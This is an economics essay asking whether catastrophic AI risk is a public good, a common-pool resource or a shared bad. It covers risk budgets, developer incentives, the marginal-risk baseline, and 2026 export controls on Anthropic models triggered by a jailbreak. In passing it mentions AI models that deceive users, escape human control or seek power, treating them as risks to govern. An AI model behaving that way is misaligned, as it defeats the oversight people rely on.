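# Is catastrophic AI risk a common-pool resource, a public good or a shared bad?

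## The four kinds of goods and the terms needed to sort them

Economists sort goods by whether anyone can keep other people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for the rest. Each kind of good tends to have its own problems and need its own remedies. Writers on catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI systems cause harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control, have used these categories to describe the position of frontier developers, the organisations that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They disagree about which category fits. If safety from such a catastrophe resembles a fishery, the remedies are to limit who may enter, cap each boat's catch and monitor the boats. If it resembles a lighthouse, limiting the users achieves nothing, because one ship's use of the light leaves no less for the next, and the task is to get someone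 to pay for the lighthouse.

Both comparisons came up in an online forum debate, *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, about existential risks, which could end humanity. One participant objected to the title, arguing that commons problems have a standard solution, an owner or curator who restricts entry or charges for it. Reducing existential risk, this participant said, is more like deciding whether to build a lighthouse, where the hard part is knowing how much to spend. Another replied that risky behaviour is the resource, because the more of it one party engages in, the less remains for everyone else before the total passes what society will accept. The two were applying the same definitions to different things, the first to risk reduction and the second to risky behaviour.

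### The table and where it came from

Excludability is how feasible it is to keep someone from using or benefiting from a thing. Subtractability, which many economists call rivalry, is how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. Rating goods as high or low on each gives four kinds.

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a subscription database |
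| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Public good: a lighthouse beam |

A shared bad is a harm that falls on everyone and that nobody can opt out of. It has the same two properties as a public good, but it causes a loss instead of a benefit.

Several economists built this table over about twenty years. In 1954 Paul Samuelson used subtractability alone, defining a "collective consumption good" as one where each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* still opens its discussion with this definition. Richard Musgrave, a specialist in public finance, contributed the emphasis on exclusion. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, followed the two men's papers and letters and found that Musgrave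 was the first to define public goods by both tests, in a paper published in 1969. Richard and Peggy Musgrave then drew the two-by-two table in a 1973 textbook, with only numbers in the cells.

James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs described goods that members share without depleting them and that non-members cannot use. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons described herders who ruin a shared pasture because each keeps the whole gain from an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom combined these ideas in 1977. They added common-pool resources as a separate type, gave examples of each type and replaced "rivalry" with "subtractability". They also treated both properties as running from low to high, whereas earlier writers had treated them as present or absent.

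Samuelson and Musgrave disagreed for years about whether excludability or rivalry matters more, and their disagreement affects how the table can be used to choose a policy. Musgrave at first held that markets fail to supply public goods because sellers cannot exclude people who do not pay. Samuelson answered with the example of an uncrowded road. A toll collector could keep drivers off it, but the toll would be wasteful, because the drivers who turned back would lose a benefit even though their driving would have taken nothing from anyone else. Musgrave had accepted the point by the end of the 1960s. The case for excluding people from a good therefore depends on whether use depletes it, and the ability to exclude them is not itself a reason to do so.

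Goods also move between cells. Anyone with a receiver could once tune in to a radio broadcast, but digital technology now lets broadcasters shut out people who have not paid. Cars count as private goods partly because locks are cheap and the state pursues thieves. British ports could even charge for lighthouses. Nobody could stop a passing ship from using the light, but the ports controlled access to berths, so they could collect light dues from shipowners based on tonnage.

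Subtractability also changes, often with the length of time considered. Margaret McKean's table of the four types lists an environmental sink (air or water that absorbs waste) twice, as a public good at a given instant and as a common-pool good over time. One factory's smoke in an afternoon barely reduces the air's capacity to absorb more, but decades of smoke from many factories reduce it noticeably. Anyone who classifies a good therefore has to state the period they have in mind.

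### Stocks, units and owners

A fishing ground and the fish taken from it belong in different cells. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the book behind much of the modern study of shared resources, Elinor Ostrom separates the resource system, which is a stock, from the resource units that people take out of it, which are a flow. The fishing ground is a system and the tonnes of fish landed are its units, just as an irrigation canal is a system and the cubic metres of water taken from it are its units. Her list of systems also includes bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, so a resource system doesn't have to be natural.

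The units that users take from the system are fully subtractable, since once one boat catches a fish, no other boat can. The users share the system itself, so a repair to an irrigation canal benefits every irrigator on it, including those who did not help with the work. A renewable stock lasts as long as average withdrawals do not exceed average replenishment. If 1,000 tonnes of fish grow by 100 tonnes a year, the boats can land 100 tonnes a year indefinitely. If they land 150 tonnes a year, the stock shrinks, and past some point its growth shrinks too.

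Taking units and maintaining the stock create separate problems. An appropriation problem is how to get users of a shared resource to take less from it. A provision problem is how to get beneficiaries to help create or maintain something shared. Ostrom defines the two slightly differently, counting withdrawals that damage the stock as a provision problem because they affect later years. Every common-pool resource has both problems to some extent. A lighthouse has only a provision problem, because ships don't use up its light.

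Ostrom concludes from this that results about public goods also hold for common-pool resources if they follow only from the difficulty of excluding people, as the temptation to free-ride does above all. Results that depend on a public good not being depleted by use cannot be applied to how people take fish or water, which use does deplete.

In practice, problems of appropriation and provision interact. Irrigators who think the water shares are unfair may refuse to maintain the canal, so a failure of appropriation can cause a visible failure of provision. Writing and enforcing the rules is also a public good for the users, since everyone benefits from an orderly fishery whether or not they helped to police it. Even a group whose only obvious problem is overfishing therefore has to solve a public-good problem first.

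A common-pool resource can be owned by a state, a company, a community or nobody. Hardin's pasture was open to all, which Cole and Ostrom (2012) point out in *Property Systems and Rights in Natural Resources* made it an open-access system, one with no property regime. Under common property, a defined group holds the resource, decides who belongs and sets rules on what members may take. Hardin predicted ruin for herders who had no such rules.

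Writers use the word "commons" both for a kind of good and for a kind of ownership. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, uses it mainly for ownership. On this view, a pooled dataset or a shared computing cluster is a commons because a community holds the decision rights, and subtractability affects how hard the arrangement is to sustain. People can turn many things into a commons in this sense by reorganising them, but doing so does not turn a public good, such as a lighthouse beam, into a common-pool resource, such as a fishery.

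### The two payoff formulas

Simple games make the difference between the two problems exact. In the public-good game, N players each start with an endowment e, and player i puts an amount gᵢ into a shared project. The player ends up with

payoff of player i = (e − gᵢ) + m × G

where G is the sum of everyone's contributions and m lies between 1/N and 1. Each player keeps what they do not contribute and receives m for every unit that anyone contributes, themselves included. Because m is below 1, a unit contributed returns less than a unit to the contributor. Because m is above 1/N, the same unit returns more than a unit to the players as a group. The formula adds the contributions together, which is only one possible aggregation rule, the rule by which separate efforts combine into the total supplied.

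In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, ten players have €10 each, and an experimenter doubles whatever they contribute and divides it equally among them, so m is 0.2. If all ten contribute everything, each ends up with €20. If one player keeps the €10 while the other nine contribute theirs, the pot doubles to €180 and everyone gets €18, which leaves the player who kept the €10 with €28. Whatever the others do, a player gains 80 cents by keeping a euro, because contributing it returns only 20 cents to that player. Ten self-interested players therefore contribute nothing and finish with €10 each instead of €20.

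A higher m weakens this temptation without removing it. In CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, four farmers choose whether to contribute to an irrigation system. The payoffs imply that each contribution costs the contributor $10 and brings each of the four farmers $8, an m of 0.8. One farmer, Kim, gets $22 if all four contribute and $24 if she alone abstains. If nobody else contributes, she loses $2 by contributing and breaks even by abstaining. In every case, abstaining leaves her $2 better off and costs the other three farmers a combined $24.

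Once m exceeds 1, the dilemma disappears because each player gains by contributing, even alone. One exchange in the forum debate on existential risk was in effect about m. A participant argued that someone who makes a disproportionate effort to prevent a catastrophe still ends up much better off if the effort succeeds, unlike a herder who is the only one to limit grazing. Another replied that the expected personal return is negative once the probabilities are factored in. That reply looks right for an ordinary citizen, but less clearly so for a developer whose own models create much of the risk.

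In the common-pool game, player i divides the endowment between an outside activity that pays w per unit and the shared resource, into which the player puts xᵢ:

payoff of player i = w × (e − xᵢ) + (xᵢ / X) × F(X)

Here X is all players' combined use, and F(X) is the total yield, which rises and then falls as X grows. Each player's share of the yield equals their share of the use.

In a simple example, three fishers each have ten working days. A fisher earns the equivalent of one crate of fish for each day worked on land. If the three spend a combined X days at sea, they catch a total of 13X − X² crates.

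| Days at sea per fisher | Total days at sea | Total catch (crates) | Payoff per fisher (crates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 42 | 8 + 14 = 22 |
| 3 | 9 | 36 | 7 + 12 = 19 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

The group does best at two days each. If one fisher goes out for a third day, the total catch stays at 42 crates, but that fisher's share rises from a third (14 crates) to three-sevenths (18 crates). The other two fishers lose two crates each. After giving up a day's pay on land, the first fisher is still three crates better off. The others have the same incentive to add a day. The only stable outcome is three days each, where no one can gain by changing only their own days. All three then spend 50% more days at sea than at two days each, and together they catch fewer fish.

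Open access makes this much worse. If eleven fishers share the ground and each acts in their own interest, they end up fishing one day each, and a day at sea brings in two crates, compared with one for a day on land. As more fishers arrive, that gap shrinks towards zero. Economists call this rent dissipation, because boats still land fish but the surplus the ground could have given its users is lost. This all happens within a single season. If heavy fishing also shrinks the stock, the same number of days brings in a smaller catch the next year.

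Self-interested people contribute too little to the public good because most of the benefit goes to others, and they overuse the fishery because most of the loss falls on others. The games also differ in strategy. Withholding is the best choice in the public-good game whatever the others do, whereas a fisher's best choice depends on how much the neighbours fish. A fisher does best by fishing four days if the other two fish two days each, and two days if they fish four each. Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006), in *The Role of Rivalry*, argue that the degree of rivalry is the fundamental difference between the games, and complain that researchers often treat them alike.

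Elinor Ostrom's best-known findings concern common-pool resources. She compared irrigation systems, fisheries, pastures and forests that users had managed for a long time, sometimes centuries, with others that had failed, and looked for rules that the lasting systems shared. The specific rules varied too much from place to place, but at a more general level she found eight regularities, which she called design principles, such as clear boundaries around the resource and its users, and monitors who answer to those users. All her cases involve resources whose units are depleted by use, so the principles do not automatically extend to goods without such units. Garrido-Merchán applies all eight to the data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy that go into AI, but does not include catastrophic risk in that list. He argues that each of the listed resources is subtractable in some respect.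 For instance, copying a dataset leaves it intact, but hosting and curating it take up labour and machines that others could have used.

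## What is being classified, and who can be excluded from it

"AI safety" is a name for several different things, and they do not all belong in the same cell of the table. Anyone who wants to classify it has to say first which of them they mean. At least five come up in the debate:

- the condition of living at low risk of an AI catastrophe
- safety knowledge, such as a finding about how to tell when a model is deceiving its users
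- safety tools and evaluations, the software and tests with which developers check a model
- the compute (computing power) and skilled staff that produce the knowledge and the tools
- the opportunity to build frontier models, which is not itself safety but which many safety rules would restrict

In their literature review *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) gave an early reason for separating cases. They explained that collective action on AI takes different forms, depending on whether the goods are excludable or rivalrous and whether one actor or several determine the outcome. They considered government regulation, private markets and self-organised communities as solutions, and concluded that no single type was likely to deal with the whole range of problems.

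### The five items under both tests

| Item | Can anyone keep others out? | Does use leave less for others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Living at low risk** | No. A global catastrophe reaches people whether or not they helped to prevent it | No. One person's safety takes nothing from another's | Public good |
| **Safety knowledge** | For a while, through secrecy or patents, but hardly at all after publication | No. Any number of developers can apply the same finding | Club good while secret, public good once published |
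| **Safety tools and evaluations** | Yes, while the owner controls access | Copies of software do not run out, but a test can wear out | Club good while restricted, public good once published, with some wear |
| **Compute and skilled staff** | Yes. Owners and employers decide who gets them | Yes. A chip or an engineer busy on one job cannot do another | Private good |
| **Opportunity to build frontier models** | Largely. Cost, chips and law keep most people out | Disputed. Building takes up chips and staff, and may also use up a shared risk budget | Club good if building uses nothing up; closer to a common-pool resource if it does and exclusion fails |

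The case for calling low risk a public good goes back at least to Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. They call systems safe if people can steer them and they inhibit clear misuse, such as political violence. They argue that safety is non-excludable because nobody has to pay to benefit from a system's safe operation, and non-rivalrous because any number of people can benefit. This argument works better for harm to bystanders than for harm to customers. A company can sell a chatbot that does not manipulate its users, and people who don't subscribe gain little from it, but the company cannot sell only its subscribers protection from a model that escapes human control.

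Safety knowledge starts out excludable, because a developer that finds a better way to look inside a model can keep the method secret or patent it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) expect such restrictions to be temporary, because AI researchers have usually published their work openly and findings end up influencing practice across the field. But if a company keeps a method secret for two years, the method is a club good during that time, which may be most of its useful life in a fast-moving field.

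Training data can be a safety tool too. Chan and colleagues give the example of developers training models to behave better by using human judgements about which answers are less harmful. Such data is expensive to collect, so each developer has a reason to let somebody else pay for it, and a developer that takes the time to collect it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Chan and colleagues concede that this depends on how much customers care about safety, which they say needs more study. They propose a publicly run data trust that would pay for the data and publish it.

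They would not publish everything, however. If a test's questions end up in a model's training data, a high score may only mean that the model has seen them before. Developers often keep their training data private, so outsiders have trouble checking whether this has happened. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that the trust keep some important evaluations, including tests of whether a model tends to seek power, separate from the training data it supplies. For these evaluations, some exclusion preserves the good, which is unusual for information.

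Compute is the simplest item to classify. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days. If its safety team uses 60,000 chip-days to test a model, the team training the next model has 240,000 left. A hundred other developers can read the report from that test without using it up.

### Public ends and private means

Blomquist and colleagues divide the public goods related to AI into three layers. The technical layer contains the basic safety and reliability of AI systems, along with shared testing frameworks and safety protocols. The knowledge layer contains scientific understanding. The institutional layer contains governance frameworks and practices such as planning responses to incidents. They are undecided on whether knowledge is a public good in its own right or only a tool for supplying the core good, as medical knowledge is for public health.

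A non-excludable good can depend on inputs that are excludable, rivalrous or both. Any government can copy another's plan for responding to an AI incident, but the specialists who can carry it out can only work in one place at a time. Classifying safety as a public good therefore does little to explain how to obtain its inputs. A government can buy chips and hire evaluators in ordinary markets, although, as with any public good, it has a reason to let others pay.

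The layers are less helpful for sorting. The technical layer includes both the safety of AI systems, which nobody can withhold, and the tools that help achieve it, which their owners can withhold. Blomquist and colleagues also compare seven ways of framing the public good, from technical safety to human agency, and describe how each is non-rivalrous and non-excludable. Some of these descriptions show only that people could share the good. For scientific understanding, they note that people can access knowledge openly, and for development infrastructure, they have in mind basic AI capabilities that are available to all. But a good that its owner chooses to share is still excludable if the owner could stop sharing it.

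Sharing safety work can also spread capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox": many safety measures need sophisticated AI to work, and some research that makes models safer also makes them more powerful. Better interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can help people oversee the model and can also help engineers build riskier applications. Blomquist and colleagues think developers can separate some kinds of safety work from capability work fairly cleanly, such as monitoring for harmful output, testing protocols, auditing tools and shutdown mechanisms. They see other kinds as closely tied to capability work, such as alignment research, which aims to make models do what people intend, and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems that are hard for humans to check.

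A government may therefore keep a safety tool secret to protect its lead over a rival, even if sharing the tool would make both countries safer. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that this could compromise the tool's non-rivalry as well as its non-excludability. They are right about excludability, because secrecy excludes others from the tool. But their point about rivalry confuses the tool with the lead it protects. The tool works just as well for its first owner after a rival copies it. The owner loses its lead, which is rivalrous because two countries cannot both be ahead.

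The paper proposes sharing safety advances through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing the principles of a method while protecting its sensitive details. Either arrangement would deliberately turn part of the knowledge into a club good. That restriction seems reasonable for a method that would help people build dangerous systems, but not for an incident plan or a shutdown mechanism. Companies also have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work, which critics call safety-washing.

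Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling AI safety a global public good dilutes accountability, because it can make safety sound like everyone's job when people often hold the leading developers and states responsible for it. Blomquist and colleagues draw a parallel with climate negotiations, in which developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their growth, and which led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Companies might also invest less in safety research if others expected them to pay for it and give away the results.

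The worry about accountability is a fair prediction of how governments and companies will use the phrase, but the economics doesn't justify that use. Low risk is non-excludable in the sense that everyone benefits from it, which doesn't make everyone responsible for creating the risk or able to reduce it. For frontier models, both of those groups are small. The worry about investment is harder to answer because it would remain even if everyone agreed on who was responsible.

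### What the 2024 statements call a public good

In 2024, several international groups described AI safety, or something close to it, as a global public good, but they did not all mean the same thing.

In September of that year, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In their statement, they called on the world to "recognize AI safety as a global public good" because the risks are global. Gardels reproduces the statement at length in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Blomquist and colleagues read it as treating safety protocols and verification methods as the public good. The text better fits a reading in which the public good is the condition of low risk, because it recommends protocols and verification as ways to avert catastrophe. It also recommends research funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on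 AI research and development.

The Manhattan Declaration, signed by 21 researchers and policy specialists, came out in the same month, during the UN General Assembly. Blomquist and colleagues say the signatories see scientific knowledge about AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks as the fundamental public good. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the declaration as promoting AI itself as a global public good. These claims are very different, because a published finding about AI is hard to withhold from anyone, while a company can cut off a customer's access to its model in seconds.

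The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI also published its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that September. Blomquist and colleagues give it the broadest reading of all, in which public goods range from technical safety and scientific knowledge to institutional capacity and development infrastructure. But the sentence they quote from it uses the phrase more narrowly, for the pooling of scientific knowledge. The report's recommendations are wide-ranging, and include a scientific panel, an exchange for AI standards and a global fund to narrow the gap between countries with and without AI. Such a fund would mostly pay for private goods such as chips and training.

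A Chinese report released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 adds another candidate for what is being classified. Its title refers to AI safety, but according to Blomquist and colleagues, the term there mainly means the capacity to govern AI, which countries can learn from one another.

Because one label covers so many candidates, a writer can easily show that one of them is a public good and then assume that another has the same properties. Most often, the writer starts with safety knowledge, shows that any number of developers can use a finding and that findings are hard to keep secret, and concludes that low risk is a public good for the same reasons. Blomquist and colleagues, though careful elsewhere, do this at one point. They argue that the protection from safety measures spreads across borders, and their example is interpretability research, which spreads because other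 researchers learn about it.

The conclusion is true, since low risk is a public good, but the reasons given for it apply to a different good, the knowledge of how to reduce risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each create a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, about 3% in total, and someone finds a technique that halves the chance from any system that uses it. If the discoverer publishes the technique and only one developer adopts it, the knowledge is a public good, but the total risk is still about 2.5%. If the discoverer instead shares it privately with the three developers and they all adopt it, the knowledge is a club good, but the risk falls to about 1.5% for everyone on Earth, including people who never hear of the technique.

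Treating AI risk as only a shortage of safety knowledge leads to the wrong remedy. Governments could fix that shortage by funding research and publishing the results, and that would be money well spent. But lower risk also requires the developers who create the risk to apply what is known. Even when the research is public, applying it takes them time and money and may lose them customers.

### Who can be kept out, and from what

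No government or company can limit protection from a global catastrophe to the people who paid to prevent it. Building a frontier model is different, because cost, access to chips and the law exclude most of the world's people and organisations.

Cost keeps more developers out of frontier AI than any other barrier. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the data and compute required had given private companies a near-monopoly on the largest models, and that academic and non-profit groups struggled to match their spending. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) still lists only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having a clear lead. It names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as others that build frontier models. But nobody sets this barrier, so nobody can raise it to keep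 out a dangerous developer, and it falls whenever engineers find a cheaper method.

Governments can control access to chips. The United States has limited exports of advanced chips and the lithography equipment used to make them, partly to hold back Chinese AI. An analysis in Lawfare argues that three years of tightening failed to open a lasting gap and that Chinese developers now work at or near the frontier. Part of the evidence is the growing use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many models, they went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Traffic on one platform reflects price as well as capability, and the gap might have been narrower still without the controls, but the controls did not exclude Chinese developers.

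In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly law can exclude people from using AI models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government 30 days to examine new models before other trusted partners received them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this arrangement as voluntary and short of formal licensing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

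According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company objected that the flaws found with it were minor and that other public models could find them too. It complied anyway, and shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

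Access returned in stages. About two weeks after the order, Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reported that the department had allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access resumed the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. Within nineteen days, the models went from general availability to no access outside the company, then to access for a short list of approved users, and then back to general availability.

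The order restricted the use of finished models but did not forbid Anthropic from training new ones. However, a developer that cannot release a model has trouble recovering the cost of building it, so control over release also gives the government weak control over building. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the administration now has a licensing system in practice. Conner's Center for American Progress article points to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited that model to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and reportedly received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The think tank, a critic of the administration, infers but does not show that fear of Anthropic's treatment influenced OpenAI. The sequence of events is consistent with that inference.

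It is uncertain whether the law allows this kind of exclusion. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) explains that US rules can treat releasing technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends it a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. The department's earlier rules treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls, and held that the mere possibility of access to a technology did not count as releasing it. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing was novel and uncertain. At least one company had sued over the order by 23 June.

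A developer's choices also affect how excludable a model is. In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) call language models quasi-public goods because millions of people can use one at the same time but its owner can restrict access. They score five families of models for non-excludability on a scale from 0 to 1, using licences, means of access and prices. Qwen, which its Chinese developer releases under a permissive licence, scores 1.00 and Meta's Llama 0.75, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all score 0.30. Their non-rivalry scores are harder to accept. Qwen gets only 0.30, well below Claude's 0.98, because the measure relies on request limits and user numbers. This measure may suit a busy online service, but downloading Qwen's weights doesn't reduce their availability to anyone else.

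Publishing a model's weights is very hard to undo. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are published, and that export controls can only work at the right chokepoints. An order like the one in June would have achieved little against a model that thousands of people had already copied. Keeping the weights private doesn't fully exclude rivals either. They can use distillation, which involves asking a model huge numbers of questions and training their own system on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

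None of these measures excluded anyone from safety. If the June order made the world any safer, it did so for people in Paris and Beijing as much as in Washington, and all of them remained exposed to every other developer's models. The order did show that a government can act on the few organisations that build frontier models, even though nobody can charge the billions who benefit from restraint. Those organisations also form a group with a fairly clear boundary, which is the first of Ostrom's design principles.

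The scientists at the Venice meeting suggested that states could open their markets only to those who comply with global safety standards, an arrangement similar to the British ports' light dues. This would put pressure on any developer that needs foreign customers, but much less on a military programme that does not plan to sell its models.

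## Whether developers draw down a shared risk budget

To call AI risk a common-pool resource, one has to show that building a frontier model uses up something all developers share. Chips and engineers' time don't qualify, because they already belong to somebody. The best candidate is a risk budget, which treats a ceiling on total acceptable risk as an amount that activities use up. Suppose people will accept at most a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in any year. A developer whose models create a 0.6% chance has used more than half of that, and everyone else has to stay within the remaining 0.4%. One side of the forum debate on existential risk meant this when it described risky behaviour as the resource.

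### How separate risks add up

Let p₁ be the chance that the first developer causes a catastrophe in a given year, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on up to pₙ. The world avoids a catastrophe only if every developer avoids causing one. If their failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one developer makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chances of avoiding catastrophe multiply:

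total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers each run a 1% risk. What is the total? | 1 − 0.99⁵ | 4.9% |
| Five developers share a 1% ceiling equally. What does each get? | 1 − the fifth root of 0.99 | 0.20% |
| One of the five takes 0.6%. What can each of the other four take? | 1 − the fourth root of (0.99 ÷ 0.994) | 0.10% |
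| Total risk is 1% a year. What is the risk over 30 years? | 1 − 0.99³⁰ | 26% |

The third row shows subtractability, since one developer takes 0.6% and halves what is left for each of the others. Adding a sixth developer would have a similar effect, cutting an equal share from 0.20% to 0.17%.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, simplifies these accounts by measuring risk as a hazard rate, which is how likely a catastrophe is in a given month if none has occurred so far. Monthly hazards can be added together, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. The hazards of independent developers add up in the same way, so a regulator could in principle set the ceiling as a total hazard and divide it among developers, much as fisheries regulators allocate tonnes of fish.

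The incentives also resemble those in a fishery. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each laboratory gains from moving faster but bears only part of the added hazard, just as a fisher who spends an extra day at sea bears only part of the loss from depleting the stock. In this model, adding laboratories makes each one race harder, provided that the number of laboratories does not itself change the industry's hazard at a given level of research.

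This arithmetic assumes that the developers' risks are independent, which is doubtful because the companies hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods. If all five relied on one safety technique that either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the total risk would be 1%, not 4.9%, and four of them could shut down without lowering it. If about half of each developer's risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total would be about 3%. Whatever the correlation, the total must lie between the largest individual risk (1% here) and the sum of all the risks (5%).

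A regulator who wrongly assumed independence would therefore usually overstate the total risk and set developers' shares too low. That is safer than the opposite error, but the regulator would also overestimate how much one developer's restraint reduces the total. The formula takes each developer's risk as given, but if competition leads developers to cut corners, one company's haste raises the others' risks as well as its own.

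### A ceiling is not a stock

Developers draw down a shared risk budget only if there is a ceiling on total risk. Without one, each developer adds to a shared bad. If one developer runs a 1% risk of catastrophe, the next can still run its own 1% risk, and the total rises to about 2%. A fishing ground is different because it can run short of fish even if no one has set a limit.

If a regulator capped total risk, assigned each developer a share and stopped any that exceeded it, the shares would be private goods rather than a common-pool resource, because they would be excludable as well as subtractable, like tradable fishing quotas. The common-pool description fits best when the public will tolerate only a limited amount of risk but nobody divides that amount or enforces the limit. Early or reckless developers can then use up the tolerance that others were counting on. Frontier AI is arguably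 in this position now, although nobody has established how much risk the public would tolerate.

The comparison with a fishery is weaker when it comes to time. A fish stock regrows, and its growth rate determines how much a well-run fishery can catch each year. A risk budget has no growth rate, so a regulator would have to choose the period it covers. A ceiling of 1% a year permits a 26% chance of catastrophe over 30 years. A ceiling of 1% for the whole 30 years permits only about 0.03% a year, or less than 0.007% for each developer if five share it equally.

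Under the 30-year ceiling, a year without a catastrophe does not restore the risk budget used that year. After ten such years, a developer might argue that its budget should be full again because the risks it took had caused no harm. The argument has some merit, because a lucky decade leaves the world intact, while a decade of heavy fishing depletes the fish stock. But a regulator that accepted the argument every year would in effect return to the annual ceiling and its 26% risk.

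A closed season lets a fishery recover, but a pause in AI development would not restore the risk budget. Gan separates state hazard, which builds up every month that a model of a given capability is in use, from step hazard, which comes from advancing to a stronger model. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues to shrink the budget.

Safety research can free up some of the risk budget, because what researchers learn lowers the hazard of every later model. In Gan's numerical scenario, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling without any safety work. Lowering it to the ceiling takes at least 17 months of safety research using all of the laboratory's compute. That figure is based on one forecasting group's judgements, and nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

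Fishers also tend to get some warning, because a thinning stock means smaller catches for the same effort. That warning can fail, as it did with Newfoundland's cod, but AI developers get even less warning that they are exceeding a risk budget. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 95% if the total risk is 1% a year, and still 77% if it is 5% a year. Five quiet years are therefore weak evidence that developers have stayed within a 1% ceiling. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which would help, but someone would still have to estimate how often a near miss turns into a catastrophe.

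### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many developers look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already create, and do not try to measure their share of a total. Koessler and colleagues think an increase over a baseline is usually the right measure when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one, such as AI systems that escape human control. They add that the increase should be in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

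Estimates of a model's marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the industry has no shared baseline, and developers variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. Two companies could therefore report very different marginal risks for equally dangerous models.

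If a rule measures the risk a release adds against a baseline that includes everything already on the market, the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose the models now available create a 1% annual risk of some disaster, and the rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points. After ten releases that each add the maximum, the annual risk is 2%, even though every developer has obeyed the rule.

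One release can also make the next look harmless. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and the first to release adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of a terrorist attack. The second developer can then correctly argue that its release adds almost no risk, because terrorists who could use its model can already use the first. But the first developer can now make the same argument, since withdrawing its model would achieve little while the second stayed available. Each model's marginal risk is near zero, so neither developer has to account for the 0.5 points that the two models together have added.

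This makes marginal risk a poor unit for a budget. In a fishery, every fish landed counts against one boat, so the boats' catches add up to the total, but developers' marginal risks need not add up to the total risk. Koessler and colleagues also warn against including models that competitors are expected to release in the baseline. If every company did that, each might behave recklessly partly because it assumed the others would. Some developers already refer to marginal risk in their safety policies, so the choice of baseline has practical consequences.

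### What carbon budgets have that risk budgets lack

The objection that people choose the risk ceiling is not decisive, because people also choose the ceiling behind a carbon budget. Governments decide how much warming to accept, and scientists estimate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before reaching that level. The European Union (EU) also caps emissions from power stations and factories and issues permits up to the cap. A factory that runs out of permits faces a real shortage even though a rule created it. A risk ceiling could create scarcity in the same way.

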